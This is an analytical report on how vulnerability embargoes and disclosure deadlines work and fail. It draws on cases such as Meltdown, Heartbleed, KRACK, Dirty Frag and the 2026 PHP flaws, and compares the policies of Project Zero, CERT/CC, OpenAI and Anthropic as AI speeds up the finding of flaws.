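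Project Zero, a Google team that searches many companies' products for flaws, reported Meltdown and Spectre to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. The team normally publishes after 90 days. Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that Project Zero extended the period to 9 January 2018 because the fixes needed so much coordination. A Microsoft manager quoted in TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* said that thousands of people eventually worked on the fixes, and was shocked that the secret had lasted as long as it did.

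The embargo leaked through Linux, whose developers work in public. During the autumn they posted a large change to how the kernel separates its memory from that of ordinary programs. The chief executive of Atlantic.net, a smaller cloud company, told Dubois (2018, *Anatomy of a Security Flaw Announcement*) that its employees noticed the patches and realised something was coming. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's processors didn't need the change, and mentioned "speculative references". A security consultant said in TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown* that AMD had practically drawn a roadmap to the flaws. The Register published the story on 2 January. A demonstration exploit appeared the next day, and the companies gave up the embargo six days early.

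CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* advises participants to consider disclosing earlier after even a partial leak, since knowing that a component has a flaw can be enough for a determined person to find it. The AMD message was a partial leak, but the companies kept their planned date of 9 January for another week.

| When | Who heard |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and ARM |
| Mid-July | Google's own incident response team |
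| End of November | Red Hat |
| Just after Christmas | Most smaller firms, by the Atlantic.net chief executive's estimate |
| 3 January 2018, with the public | CERT/CC and US-CERT, the American government's response team |

Google's team heard 45 days late because of a misunderstanding. SC Magazine reported that Project Zero, which treats Google like any other company, expected the chipmakers to tell the team, while the chipmakers assumed Project Zero already had. A shared list of who had been told would have exposed the mistake on the first day.

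The narrow circle also slowed the fix. The chipmakers rarely spoke to each other, and nobody worked on web browsers until late October, when Microsoft showed that an attack could run inside one. A Google engineer said that before a joint meeting in November "we were all afraid to talk to one another." At the meeting, Google explained to Microsoft and others its method for blocking one of the attacks. Red Hat's representative had to argue for including other commercial Linux companies, even though they helped write the fixes. Telling more people in July might therefore have shortened the embargo.

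#### What Intel told Congress

Congressional committees asked why the companies had left the government out. Intel replied that before the leak it had told only companies that could help protect users. It considered the danger to power plants and similar facilities low, because their control systems seldom run untrusted programs. Intel also argued that, even if some were at risk, warning their operators would not have sped up a fix and would have made a leak more likely. SecurityWeek reported that no other company had warned US-CERT or CERT/CC either.

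Intel's argument covers only the work of writing a fix. A hospital or power company also has to test a patch before relying on it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), two committee chairs wrote that late notice to such organisations "can significantly increase the risks". Response teams also have to write instructions for everyone else. CERT/CC uses Meltdown and Spectre as its example of how a rushed coordinator can give wrong or inadequate advice, and its own first advisory told people to replace their processors. None of this work required six months' notice. A few days might have been enough, with little added risk of a leak.

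Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January, but the embargo broke early, so they got no notice. This can happen to anyone whom an embargo's organisers plan to tell in the final days.

Members of Congress were also annoyed because they believed the Chinese government had known first. The companies had told Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker. At a conference, a man from Lenovo said that only about a dozen employees had known, all of them in the United States, and that none had told the Chinese government. Nobody produced evidence that any of them had.

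### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library. One computer can check that its connection to another is alive by sending a short message, which the other sends back. An attacker could send a few letters but claim to have sent 64 kilobytes. The server would then return the letters along with whatever was next in its memory, which might include passwords or the secret key that proved the site's identity.

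Neel Mehta, a Google researcher, found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in March 2014, and Google began to patch its own servers. According to a Sydney Morning Herald timeline, the web-delivery company CloudFlare had patched by the end of March, before Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. Akamai, another web-delivery company, patched on 4 April, and Facebook also had early notice. It isn't clear who told these companies. Red Hat heard late on 6 April and told other Linux distributors that a serious flaw existed, but gave details only to those who asked. Amazon's cloud division, Yahoo and Cisco were among the companies that found out when the public did.

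OpenSSL had planned to release its fix on 9 April. On 7 April its developers learned that a Finnish company, Codenomicon, had found the same flaw independently. They decided that waiting was too dangerous now that two groups had found it within such a short time, and released the fix that day. Roughly half a million websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. On 8 April researchers read users' passwords from Yahoo's servers, and an attacker soon took about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

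Telling CloudFlare and Akamai early was defensible because each can protect many websites at once. But the distributors could have protected far more servers, and they had about a day's warning at best. OpenSSL's developers, who were responsible for the fix, did not choose who was told early. Choosing friends and business contacts is an easy way to find people who will keep a secret, but those people tend to work at large companies.

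### KRACK and early patching

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, found that an attacker within radio range could make a device reuse a Wi-Fi encryption key meant to be used only once. The attack, called KRACK, let the attacker read some of the device's traffic. Because the flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard, it affected nearly every phone, laptop and router.

Vanhoef told OpenBSD, a free operating system, about the flaw on 15 July. CERT/CC notified vendors more widely on 28 August. On 30 August, OpenBSD released a fix without saying what it was for. The public announcement came 47 days later, on 16 October.

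Jericho describes this as an embargo break in which OpenBSD published "without regard to other vendors." OpenBSD's developers answered that they had Vanhoef's permission, and Vanhoef's account agrees. The first proposed date was around the end of August. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, had complained that volunteers found it discouraging to write a fix and then hold it back for a month, and Vanhoef let OpenBSD patch quietly as a compromise. The wider embargo was then extended. OpenBSD kept to its earlier agreement, but doing so exposed other vendors' users to the risk that someone would read the patch. Vanhoef later called his decision a mistake and said he would tell OpenBSD closer to the release date in future.

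OpenBSD's users had protection seven weeks sooner, and nobody is known to have worked out KRACK from the patch. An organiser could not rely on such luck now that people use AI tools to monitor public code for quiet fixes. Extending an embargo also needs fresh agreement from everyone, including participants who have permission to release a patch first.

Vendors also publish early by accident. Jericho gives the example of Phoenix Technologies, which makes the software that starts a computer. In November 2023, eight days before the agreed date, Phoenix posted its advisory on a group of flaws called LogoFAIL, then removed it.

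### Suspected leaks from Microsoft's partners

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security vendors details of coming patches so they can prepare defences for their customers. Most partners get the details 24 hours before a patch is released, while a smaller vetted group can get them up to two weeks before, according to The Wire China (2025).

One well-established leak involved a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Microsoft patched the flaw on 13 March 2012, and within three days code that crashed unpatched machines was circulating on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data in the code that he had written for his private report. Cyber Security News recounts that Microsoft investigated and expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPtech, for breaking its non-disclosure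 agreement. The patch was already out when the code appeared, so the leak hurt only people who had not yet installed it.

The evidence about 2025 is much weaker. In May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest. Microsoft told MAPP partners about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). Microsoft dates the first attacks by Chinese hackers to 7 July, one day before it released a patch, ProPublica reported. The hackers then got around the patch, and victims included government agencies and energy companies.

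Dustin Childs, whose employer ran the contest, thought a partner had probably leaked. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft investigated the possibility. The timing is suspicious, but less so than it first appears. The three notices went out 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, which suggests they went to different tiers of partner. Anyone who first heard on 7 July would have had only hours to build an attack, so a leak would more probably have come from one of the earlier groups. The attackers could also have found the flaws themselves, since the contest had shown publicly in May that SharePoint could be broken, although the method stayed private.

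In August 2025 Microsoft reportedly stopped sending proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These partners now get a general written description instead, according to Paganini (2025) in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. A partner's legal duties can justify giving it less, even without proof of a leak. But the change protects less than it would have a few years ago, because an AI agent can sometimes find a flaw from a much vaguer description. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that keeping Chinese partners in the programme gives the United States a useful view of China's abilities. He also saw little sign that anyone was checking which partners behaved responsibly.

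### Dirty Frag and the outsider who published

Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in the Linux kernel that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026. He also sent patches to the public mailing list for the kernel's networking code, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). On 7 May he told the distributors through their private list and proposed a five-day embargo, but it lasted only about four hours.

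A researcher, SiCk, had published an exploit for one of the flaws. *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) explains that the fix was already in a public copy of the kernel's code. Brad Spengler, who often points out unannounced security fixes, had remarked that it resembled Copy Fail, a serious flaw from the previous month. SiCk read the change, worked out the attack and built the exploit without knowing that an embargo existed. Sam James, a Gentoo developer, welcomed SiCk's explanation because some people had blamed an insider. He added that the case "tells us a lot" about how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits (James, 2026).

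The distributors were left out. Anyone reading the public networking list could study the patch for a week before the distributors, who had to ship it, received a private warning. Kim had followed the kernel developers' advice to wait for an accepted fix before telling distributors, but that advice gives attackers a head start when the fix is developed in public.

InfoQ (2026) reported that the distributors' representatives asked Kim to publish everything and that he released a full description with his own exploit. According to The Record's *Dirty Frag*, Ubuntu and AlmaLinux had patches and temporary protections available by 8 May, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs. Publishing a warning was clearly right, because operators could switch off the affected features. Kim's decision to include his exploit is harder to defend because, by his own account, an attack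 needed both flaws to work reliably. SiCk had released only one, and the kernel had no fix for the other until about 10 May.

A second kernel embargo broke a week later. The security company Qualys had reported a flaw in ptrace, a feature that lets one program inspect another. The kernel developers published the fix on 14 May, and Qualys contacted the distributors that evening to propose an embargo until 20 May. Exploits were already public, so the list's members told Qualys to announce the flaw openly, and it did so within four hours. In its notice, quoted by James, Qualys said it was holding back its detailed advisory to give people time to patch.

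### How often embargoes break

These cases don't show how often embargoes leak, because embargoes that end on time attract little attention. Openwall's log for its private distributor lists is a better guide, since it records planned and actual dates for routine reports as well as famous ones. From January to October 2026 the lists handled 139 embargoed reports, half of which stayed private for less than seven days. Comparing the dates suggests that five embargoes ended about a day or more early: those for Dirty Frag, the ptrace flaw, a flaw in a set of basic command-line tools, the October PHP flaws, and a security breach at eMudhra, a company that issues website certificates. In at least three of the five, something about the flaw was already public, so a leak by a list member may not have been the cause.

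The 139 embargoes averaged 8.6 days and totaled about 39 months. Leaks, rediscovery and public clues together caused five breaks in that time, or 0.13 a month. If that rate held for longer embargoes, a secret would last three months about 68% of the time and six months about 47% of the time. With only five breaks, the true rate could plausibly be a third as high or twice as high. Long embargoes may also break at a different rate, because they usually cover the period when vendors are still writing a fix. Most of the logged cases already had a fix, which outsiders could sometimes see.

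Embargoes may have become more likely to break. Openwall's logs for 2024 and for January to July 2025 contain 100 embargoed reports, and none of those embargoes clearly ended early. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because if the daily risk of a break had stayed the same throughout, there would be about a 10% chance of all five breaks falling in 2026. The number of reports has grown from fewer than five a month in 2024 to 14 a month in 2026, so even a constant risk would produce more broken embargoes.

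The log contains few embargoes planned to last for months. Solar Designer (2023), who runs the lists, wrote that people had almost never reported processor flaws to them, and never more than 14 days before publication. Solar Designer also quoted an engineer at the Linux distributor SUSE, who complained that the 14-day limit leads people to share information elsewhere first and tell the lists at the last moment.

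Several long embargoes are known to have ended on schedule. Foreshadow, another flaw in Intel processors, stayed private from January to August 2018. Downfall, also in Intel processors, stayed private for almost a year until August 2023. Many vendors kept KeyTrap, a flaw that let a single malicious reply stall a DNS server, private from November 2023 until they released fixes together on 13 February 2024. According to Openwall's log, the makers of three DNS servers told distributors about KeyTrap only the day before the release, which left the distributors little time to prepare.

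A quiet leak would not show up in the log or in the successful cases. If an intruder reads a report and uses the flaw against a few chosen victims, the embargo will seem to have held.

### Whether embargoes are dead

Jericho's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* appeared shortly after Dirty Frag. Despite the title, Jericho accepts that embargoes can work and thinks that one between two vendors is much more likely to hold than one among twenty, especially if all the code is closed. His main argument is that AI tools make it easier for several people to find the same flaw, and that any one of them can end the embargo by publishing.

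Kernel developers receive duplicate reports, which supports that argument. Coopersmith (2026) quoted a message in which Jeremy Stanley, another open-source maintainer, said he was "sorely tempted" to stop handling AI-found flaws under embargo at all.

But short embargoes still seem to work for some flaws, even in the kernel, one of the most closely watched programs in the world. Openwall's lists handled 12 more kernel embargoes between the ptrace break in May and the end of October, and all of them lasted roughly until the planned date or longer. Most ran for a week or less. The kernel's rule that AI-found bugs are public probably helped, because it keeps many of the flaws that others are most likely to find off the private lists.

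The case for months-long embargoes is weaker now that AI systems can find serious flaws on their own. Meltdown, KRACK, Foreshadow, Downfall and KeyTrap all predate such systems. Even then, three teams discovered Meltdown independently, and the embargo survived because all three reported it. A months-long embargo may still be the best choice for a processor flaw that takes a year to fix, but its organisers should expect it to end early and have advice for operators ready from the start.

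For libharrow, the most useful precaution is to control when the fix becomes public. If the two volunteers have to post it publicly for testing, the distributors should get it first.

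## How long vendors get before details are published

A disclosure deadline is the date on which a finder will publish a flaw's details whether or not a fix exists. It gives a slow vendor a reason to hurry, because customers will learn about any unfixed flaw. It also limits how long operators can be at risk without knowing it. But if the vendor misses the date, attackers and operators get the details on the same day, and operators have no fix to install.

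### What the 90-day deadline achieved

Google's Project Zero adopted a 90-day deadline after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose when to publish (Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes had taken over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. Vendors did much better with the deadline. The team's figures cover 1,927 flaws from February 2015, when it began to allow a 14-day grace period, to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch.

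One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another vendor doubled how often it released security updates. Vendors may have been improving for other reasons, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over reports that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

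Vendors had good reason to believe Google would publish a flaw's details at the deadline. By July 2025, Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Meltdown and Spectre, which stayed private for 216 days.

Project Zero also argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws gave attackers little help. Its reports usually described one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. A patch also tended to arrive soon after a missed deadline. AI has weakened this argument, because building the rest of an attack now takes less skill and the number of unfixed flaws may no longer be small. Over its history, Project Zero had published about one flaw in 22 without a patch. About seven in eight of Anthropic's reported flaws, many of them recent, still had no known patch in November 2026.

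### The clocks in a disclosure policy

A typical policy sets three time limits. The reporting deadline runs from the private report to publication. The patch buffer runs from the release of a fix to the publication of technical details, which gives operators time to install the fix. A much shorter attack deadline applies when attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps victims uninformed.

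Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which the team followed from 2021 until November 2026, combined all three. If a vendor released a fix on day 47, the team published the details 30 days later, on day 77. If the fix came on day 83, the team published on day 113. If there was no fix by day 90 and none was due within the grace period, the team published immediately. For a flaw under attack, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

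Project Zero has now dropped the patch buffer. Silvanovich (2026) announced the new rule, called "Full X", in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November. The team publishes the details X days after reporting a flaw, regardless of when the fix comes out. X is currently 90. If a vendor ships a fix on day 47, its customers have 43 days to install it before the details appear, which is more than they had under the old rule. They have only a week if the vendor waits until day 83. When X falls to 30, a fix on day 28 will leave them two days.

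### How current policies compare

Most of the other major policies keep some version of these limits, but the numbers vary widely. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has a single 45-day deadline, while OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has none. The rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep the old deadlines.

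| Policy | Report to publication | Patch to full details | Flaw under attack | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | No separate wait | 7 days, under Google's general policy | Rare exceptions, as for Meltdown and Spectre |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | None stated | Sooner, with no fixed number | For changes to standards or to the core of an operating system |
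| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | None stated | May publish on credible evidence of attacks | Open-ended by default |
| Anthropic, old rule | 90 days, or release of a patch if sooner | Generally 45 days | 7 days | 14 days if a fix is on its way |
| Anthropic, new rule | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest, or release of a patch if sooner | Generally 30 days | 7 days, plus 7 on request | 14 days on request if a fix is on its way |

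Some finders allow longer still. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, from March 2026, gives vendors 120 days but lets the company tell its own customers about a flaw during that time. Those customers may use the warning well, but they get it because they pay VulnCheck.

OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but reserves the right to publish without it if, for example, the vendor doesn't respond or is unlikely to act. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI calls this an "intentionally developer-friendly stance" and says it expects its models to find increasingly complex bugs that take longer to fix properly. The policy is considerate towards volunteers who are already working as fast as they can. But when the vendor is a company that would rather spend its money elsewhere, the policy comes close to the arrangement that Project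 Zero tried for a decade and abandoned. It also makes planning hard, because vendors can't tell when OpenAI will decide they have been too slow.

VulnCheck complained in June that Anthropic's old policy contradicted itself, because it promised to share details once a patch was out and also to wait 45 days before publishing full technical details. The new policy has the same structure with shorter periods. The two promises are compatible if Anthropic publishes a general description first and the technical details later. Suppose Anthropic reports the libharrow flaw as critical in March 2027, and the volunteers release a fix on day 20. On this reading, Anthropic would publish a description on day 20 and the full details on day 50. Project Zero would publish everything on day 60. If there were no fix, Anthropic would publish on day 30, or on day 44 with an extension.

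Anthropic will also try to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't answered after 15 days, half the previous wait. For a severe flaw, that leaves the coordinator 15 days to find someone who can fix it. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days for flaws reported to it, so if CERT/CC were the coordinator, it and Anthropic would have to agree on whose deadline applied.

### Why Google and Anthropic shortened their deadlines

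Both organisations say that someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the old norms assumed that rediscovery was unlikely and that people wrote fixes at human speed. "Neither assumption holds today," it says, because models can help write fixes and a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve but gives no rate, which would strengthen its case.

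Project Zero also has a practical reason. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. Under Full X it will still track fixes, but they will no longer affect the publication date, so both sides can automate the process.

The vendors Google consulted objected to a sudden cut to the deadline. They warned that it would expose users while companies were still learning to work faster, and that staff would fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious bugs reported by others. They also thought some vendors might stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline. Google responded by spreading the reduction over almost 14 months. Anthropic is going from 90 days to 30 in one step, with about six weeks' notice.

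Anthropic's backlog shows why this may be difficult. When it announced the new rule, some high- and critical-severity flaws had already passed the old 90-day deadline without being published, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws had outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. The extra time probably helped users, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without publication may not take the next very seriously.

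The new rule excludes AI findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz also notes that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to them. This could affect many flaws, because well over half of those Anthropic had reported by November had no outside review, although its own staff may have looked at some of them. Publishing a model's guess because a volunteer didn't have time to refute it would be unfair, but some of the guesses are right, and nothing limits how long users stay uninformed about those.

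#### Whether to keep the patch buffer

The two organisations disagree about whether to keep a buffer between releasing a fix and publishing the details. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the buffer protects few people and creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic is keeping a 30-day buffer so that operators can install the fix before detailed attack instructions are public.

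For open-source software, Google has the better argument. Anyone can read the fix, but defenders have less time than attackers to study it and so gain more from an explanation. With the details of the libharrow flaw, for instance, a security vendor could check that its filter stops the malformed archive. Withholding a finished exploit for a while still seems sensible, because some attackers will copy an exploit but won't build their own.

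#### Whether severity should matter

Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline because, Silvanovich says, severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives severe flaws less time. Severity is a good reason for maintainers to fix a flaw first, but a weaker reason to publish it sooner, because unfixed critical flaws are the most harmful to publish.

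Anthropic's rule also gives maintainers a reason to dispute severity ratings. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when it differs from Anthropic's own, so a maintainer who lowers a flaw from high to medium gains 15 days. Maintainers often rate flaws lower than Claude does. Based on the figures Cornelißen cited, perhaps four in ten reports would move from the 30-day deadline to the 45-day one.

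### What pacing does to the delay

A deadline that is reasonable for one flaw may be impossible to meet for a hundred. Suppose a lab has confirmed 100 flaws in a large open-source project whose maintainers can fix four a week. The lab can send all the reports at once, or send only as many each week as the maintainers can handle.

| | All at once, 30-day deadline | All at once, 90-day deadline | Four a week, 30-day deadline |
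|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the deadline | 17 | 51 | 100 |
| Published without a fix | 83 | 49 | 0 |
| Last flaw reported | Week 1 | Week 1 | Week 25 |
| Last flaw fixed | Week 25 | Week 25 | Week 25 |

With pacing, the maintainers meet every deadline, but users wait just as long for the last fix because the delay now comes before the flaws are reported. Anyone looking only at the time between report and fix would see every flaw fixed within a week, even though the lab had known about some of them for almost six months.

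Other people may find the flaws during that wait. At a constant rediscovery rate of 0.14 a month, the rate for Android flaws in their first month, someone else would find about 32 of the 100 before they were fixed. At RAND's rate of 0.012, someone else would find only three or four. Both numbers are well below the 83 flaws that the lab would reveal to every attacker if it sent everything at once and published on day 30, and some of the people who rediscovered flaws would be honest. Pacing is therefore the better choice unless rediscovery is extremely fast. At a rate of 1 a month, someone else would find about 85 of the flaws before they were fixed. Secrecy would then protect few users, and operators would miss the warning that publication gives them.

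The lab can reduce the harm by sending the worst flaws first. If 20 of the 100 are critical, the maintainers can fix those in five weeks. If good patches let the maintainers fix eight flaws a week, the whole list would take 13 weeks. To finish within 30 days, they would have to fix more than 23 a week, nearly six times their normal rate.

Anthropic says it will try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. It reports flaws under attack immediately, regardless of that pace. It includes a suggested patch where it can.

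Findings also wait before they are sent, because human reviewers can't keep up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduces OSS Scanner, which avoids this wait by sending unreviewed findings straight to maintainers who sign up. Those maintainers hear sooner but have to check the findings themselves.

Outsiders can measure part of the wait. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that the details haven't changed. On 2 November its ledger had 7,349 entries, about 2,260 more than the flaws it had reported. Most of the difference is probably findings it has yet to report, though Anthropic may have withdrawn some. Someone who checked the ledger every day could estimate how long findings wait, but would be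 relying on dates from Anthropic's own records. A lab that paces its reports should publish this waiting time alongside its deadline.

### Whether 30 days is too short

The case for shorter deadlines rests mainly on how quickly attackers are catching up. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites figures in which the average time between a patch and the first attack fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven today, meaning the average attack starts a week before the patch. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few long-running secret attacks could pull it below zero. It still suggests that for many of the flaws that matter most, waiting for a fix doesn't keep attackers out.

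Other cases in the same article show the danger of publishing too early. Attackers first tried to use a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the advisory appeared, although nobody had published a working exploit. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours. Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their published descriptions and 7% without them. Current models would exploit far more than 7% without the descriptions, so the descriptions probably matter less now. But if a lab publishes an unfixed flaw in popular software, operators may have only hours to respond.

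Thirty days can also leave little time to write a fix. If libharrow's distributors need the patch seven days before release, the two volunteers have 23 days to confirm the flaw and fix it. The embargo on the PHP flaws of 2026 lasted about two months, twice the new limit for a severe flaw. Fixes also need testing. Madhavapeddy considers writing a security patch that breaks nothing else fundamentally more work than finding the flaw, and Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. A bad fix can leave users worse off than a late one, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw and still exploit it.

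CERT/CC thinks that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline "won't realistically help the problem". That may be too pessimistic about companies with money to spend. Mythos Preview's serious findings took two weeks to patch on average, so 30 days is often feasible for a single flaw, although that average leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. Companies can also hire more people or release updates more often, as some did in response to Project Zero.

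A 30-day default makes more sense for commercial vendors than for small open-source projects, unless the finder also supplies tested patches and sends reports at a pace the maintainers have accepted. A deadline puts pressure on people who could work faster, but it does little for a volunteer project that has too few people. The Atlantic Council reported in 2026 that security reports to curl had doubled in a year and that such surges were pushing open-source maintainers to the limit of their capacity.

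Neither kind of deadline makes operators install a fix. Silvanovich wants vendors to shorten the wait for installation as well, or to protect users in other ways in the meantime, for example by temporarily disabling the affected code. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing that it had reported a flaw, within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) explained that this was meant to get fixes faster from upstream suppliers to the companies that build the suppliers' code into products. Project Zero reasoned that such a brief notice gives attackers nothing useful, which is plausible for Android or Windows but not for a library as small as libharrow.

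If libharrow's volunteers miss the deadline, the finder still has to decide how much to publish. The finder could first publish the affected versions, the likely damage and instructions for switching off the dangerous feature, and keep the malformed archive private for a few more weeks. A capable attacker could probably rebuild the archive from that description, but operators could protect themselves the same day.

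## The PHP flaws of 2026, from first report to leak

PHP is an open-source programming language that web servers use to build pages. About 70% of websites use it, including all WordPress sites. On 21 October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Researchers using AI had shown in August how serious the problem was. Nearly a hundred organisations then worked in secret towards a joint release, but the secret leaked two days before the planned date.

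### A fix that stalled

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP's code. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software, commissioned the work. According to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the audit covered only the most critical parts of the code because its budget was limited.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the flaw, which Quarkslab hadn't reported, while fixing something else from the audit. The fullest account by a participant is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), by The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays several of PHP's developers. It explains that someone worked out in theory how an attacker might use the flaw, but nobody found a practical way to do it, and the team had more obvious problems to fix.

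The PHP security team drafted several fixes and disliked all of them. One would have broken existing programs, another could have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and another required changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and was afraid of shipping the wrong fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of resources. The security team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

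*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a mix of community members and Foundation-funded developers that runs separately from the Foundation. That may be why the dispute went on so long without anyone senior settling it. Also, no outside finder had reported the flaw, so no disclosure deadline applied. A deadline might have forced a decision, but only if a finder had persuaded the team that a flaw with no known exploit deserved one.

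### Two months of preparation

In June 2026 OpenAI started a programme to help open-source maintainers find and fix flaws with its most capable security models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) promised that security engineers would review findings before maintainers saw them. The Foundation got PHP into the programme, and the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Twelve days later, on 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same root cause as the problem from 2024.

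OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on the same day. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so the matching dates are weak evidence of how soon someone outside it would have found the flaw. The report from Wiz, another security firm, is better evidence. Wiz sent it on 24 August, 13 days after Calif's, and OpenAI's October post *Patch the Planet* credits Wiz with discovering both flaws independently. Rediscovery within 13 days is much faster than most of the rates measured before AI, although one famous case can't establish a new rate.

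From 11 August the fix was the top priority for everyone the Foundation paid to work on security. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) is an interview with the Foundation engineer who handled communication while three developers worked on the code. Dusch explained that the same mistake could appear in many places, and that missing one would have meant another release. The security team also had other reports to handle. Between 1 July and mid-October it published 15 CVEs and dealt with over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier one or described something it couldn't reproduce.

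The PHP team had to work with other distributors as well as write the fix, because the project releases source code and most people install PHP from somewhere else. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the maintainers of the ready-built images on Docker Hub all package PHP, and other developers build their own images on those. The PHP team didn't have contacts at all the large cloud hosts, so OpenAI and Wiz approached them. The team also worked with Cloudflare and other firewall vendors so that the vendors could switch on filters before release day. Because the flaws were so severe, the team helped coordinate fixes for versions of PHP that the project no longer supports.

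Two months is a long embargo for a flaw that several teams had already found, but a much shorter one could have helped attackers. OpenAI reported further ways to attack the same weakness on 18 September, 38 days after the first report. If the maintainers had released a fix after 30 days, as Anthropic's new policy would require for a severe flaw, it might have missed some of these attacks and shown attackers where to look.

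### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a general process for handling critical flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the process grew out of the PHP response. The participants therefore hadn't agreed to it in August, so the PHP case can't count as a test of it.

| Stage | Who is involved | What they do | Example from PHP |
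|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, judge its impact, then build and test a fix | The Foundation's developers searched for every place with the same mistake |
| 2 | Affected organisations that need time | Adapt the fix, test mitigations, write filters | Cloudflare prepared firewall rules |
| 3 | Governments | Prepare a public response | OpenAI and its partners briefed American and foreign agencies |
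| 4 | More distributors, providers and operators | Get ready for the release | Chainguard received full details on 17 October |
| 5 | Everyone | Install the fix, with guidance and help | PHP published update instructions and a follow-up advisory |

In the first stage, OpenAI also wants frontier models to look for ways around the proposed fix and for related flaws. This seems clearly worthwhile, since attackers will do the same once the fix is out.

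Three criteria decide who gets early notice:

- the organisation's protective role
- how long it needs to act
- whether it can handle sensitive information.

These criteria roughly match the benefit, timing and leak risk in the rule for adding one more party to an embargo. OpenAI wants to apply them equally to comparable organisations, which should make it harder for a big customer to buy its way in. But OpenAI doesn't weight the criteria, so two people could apply them to the same small distributor and still disagree.

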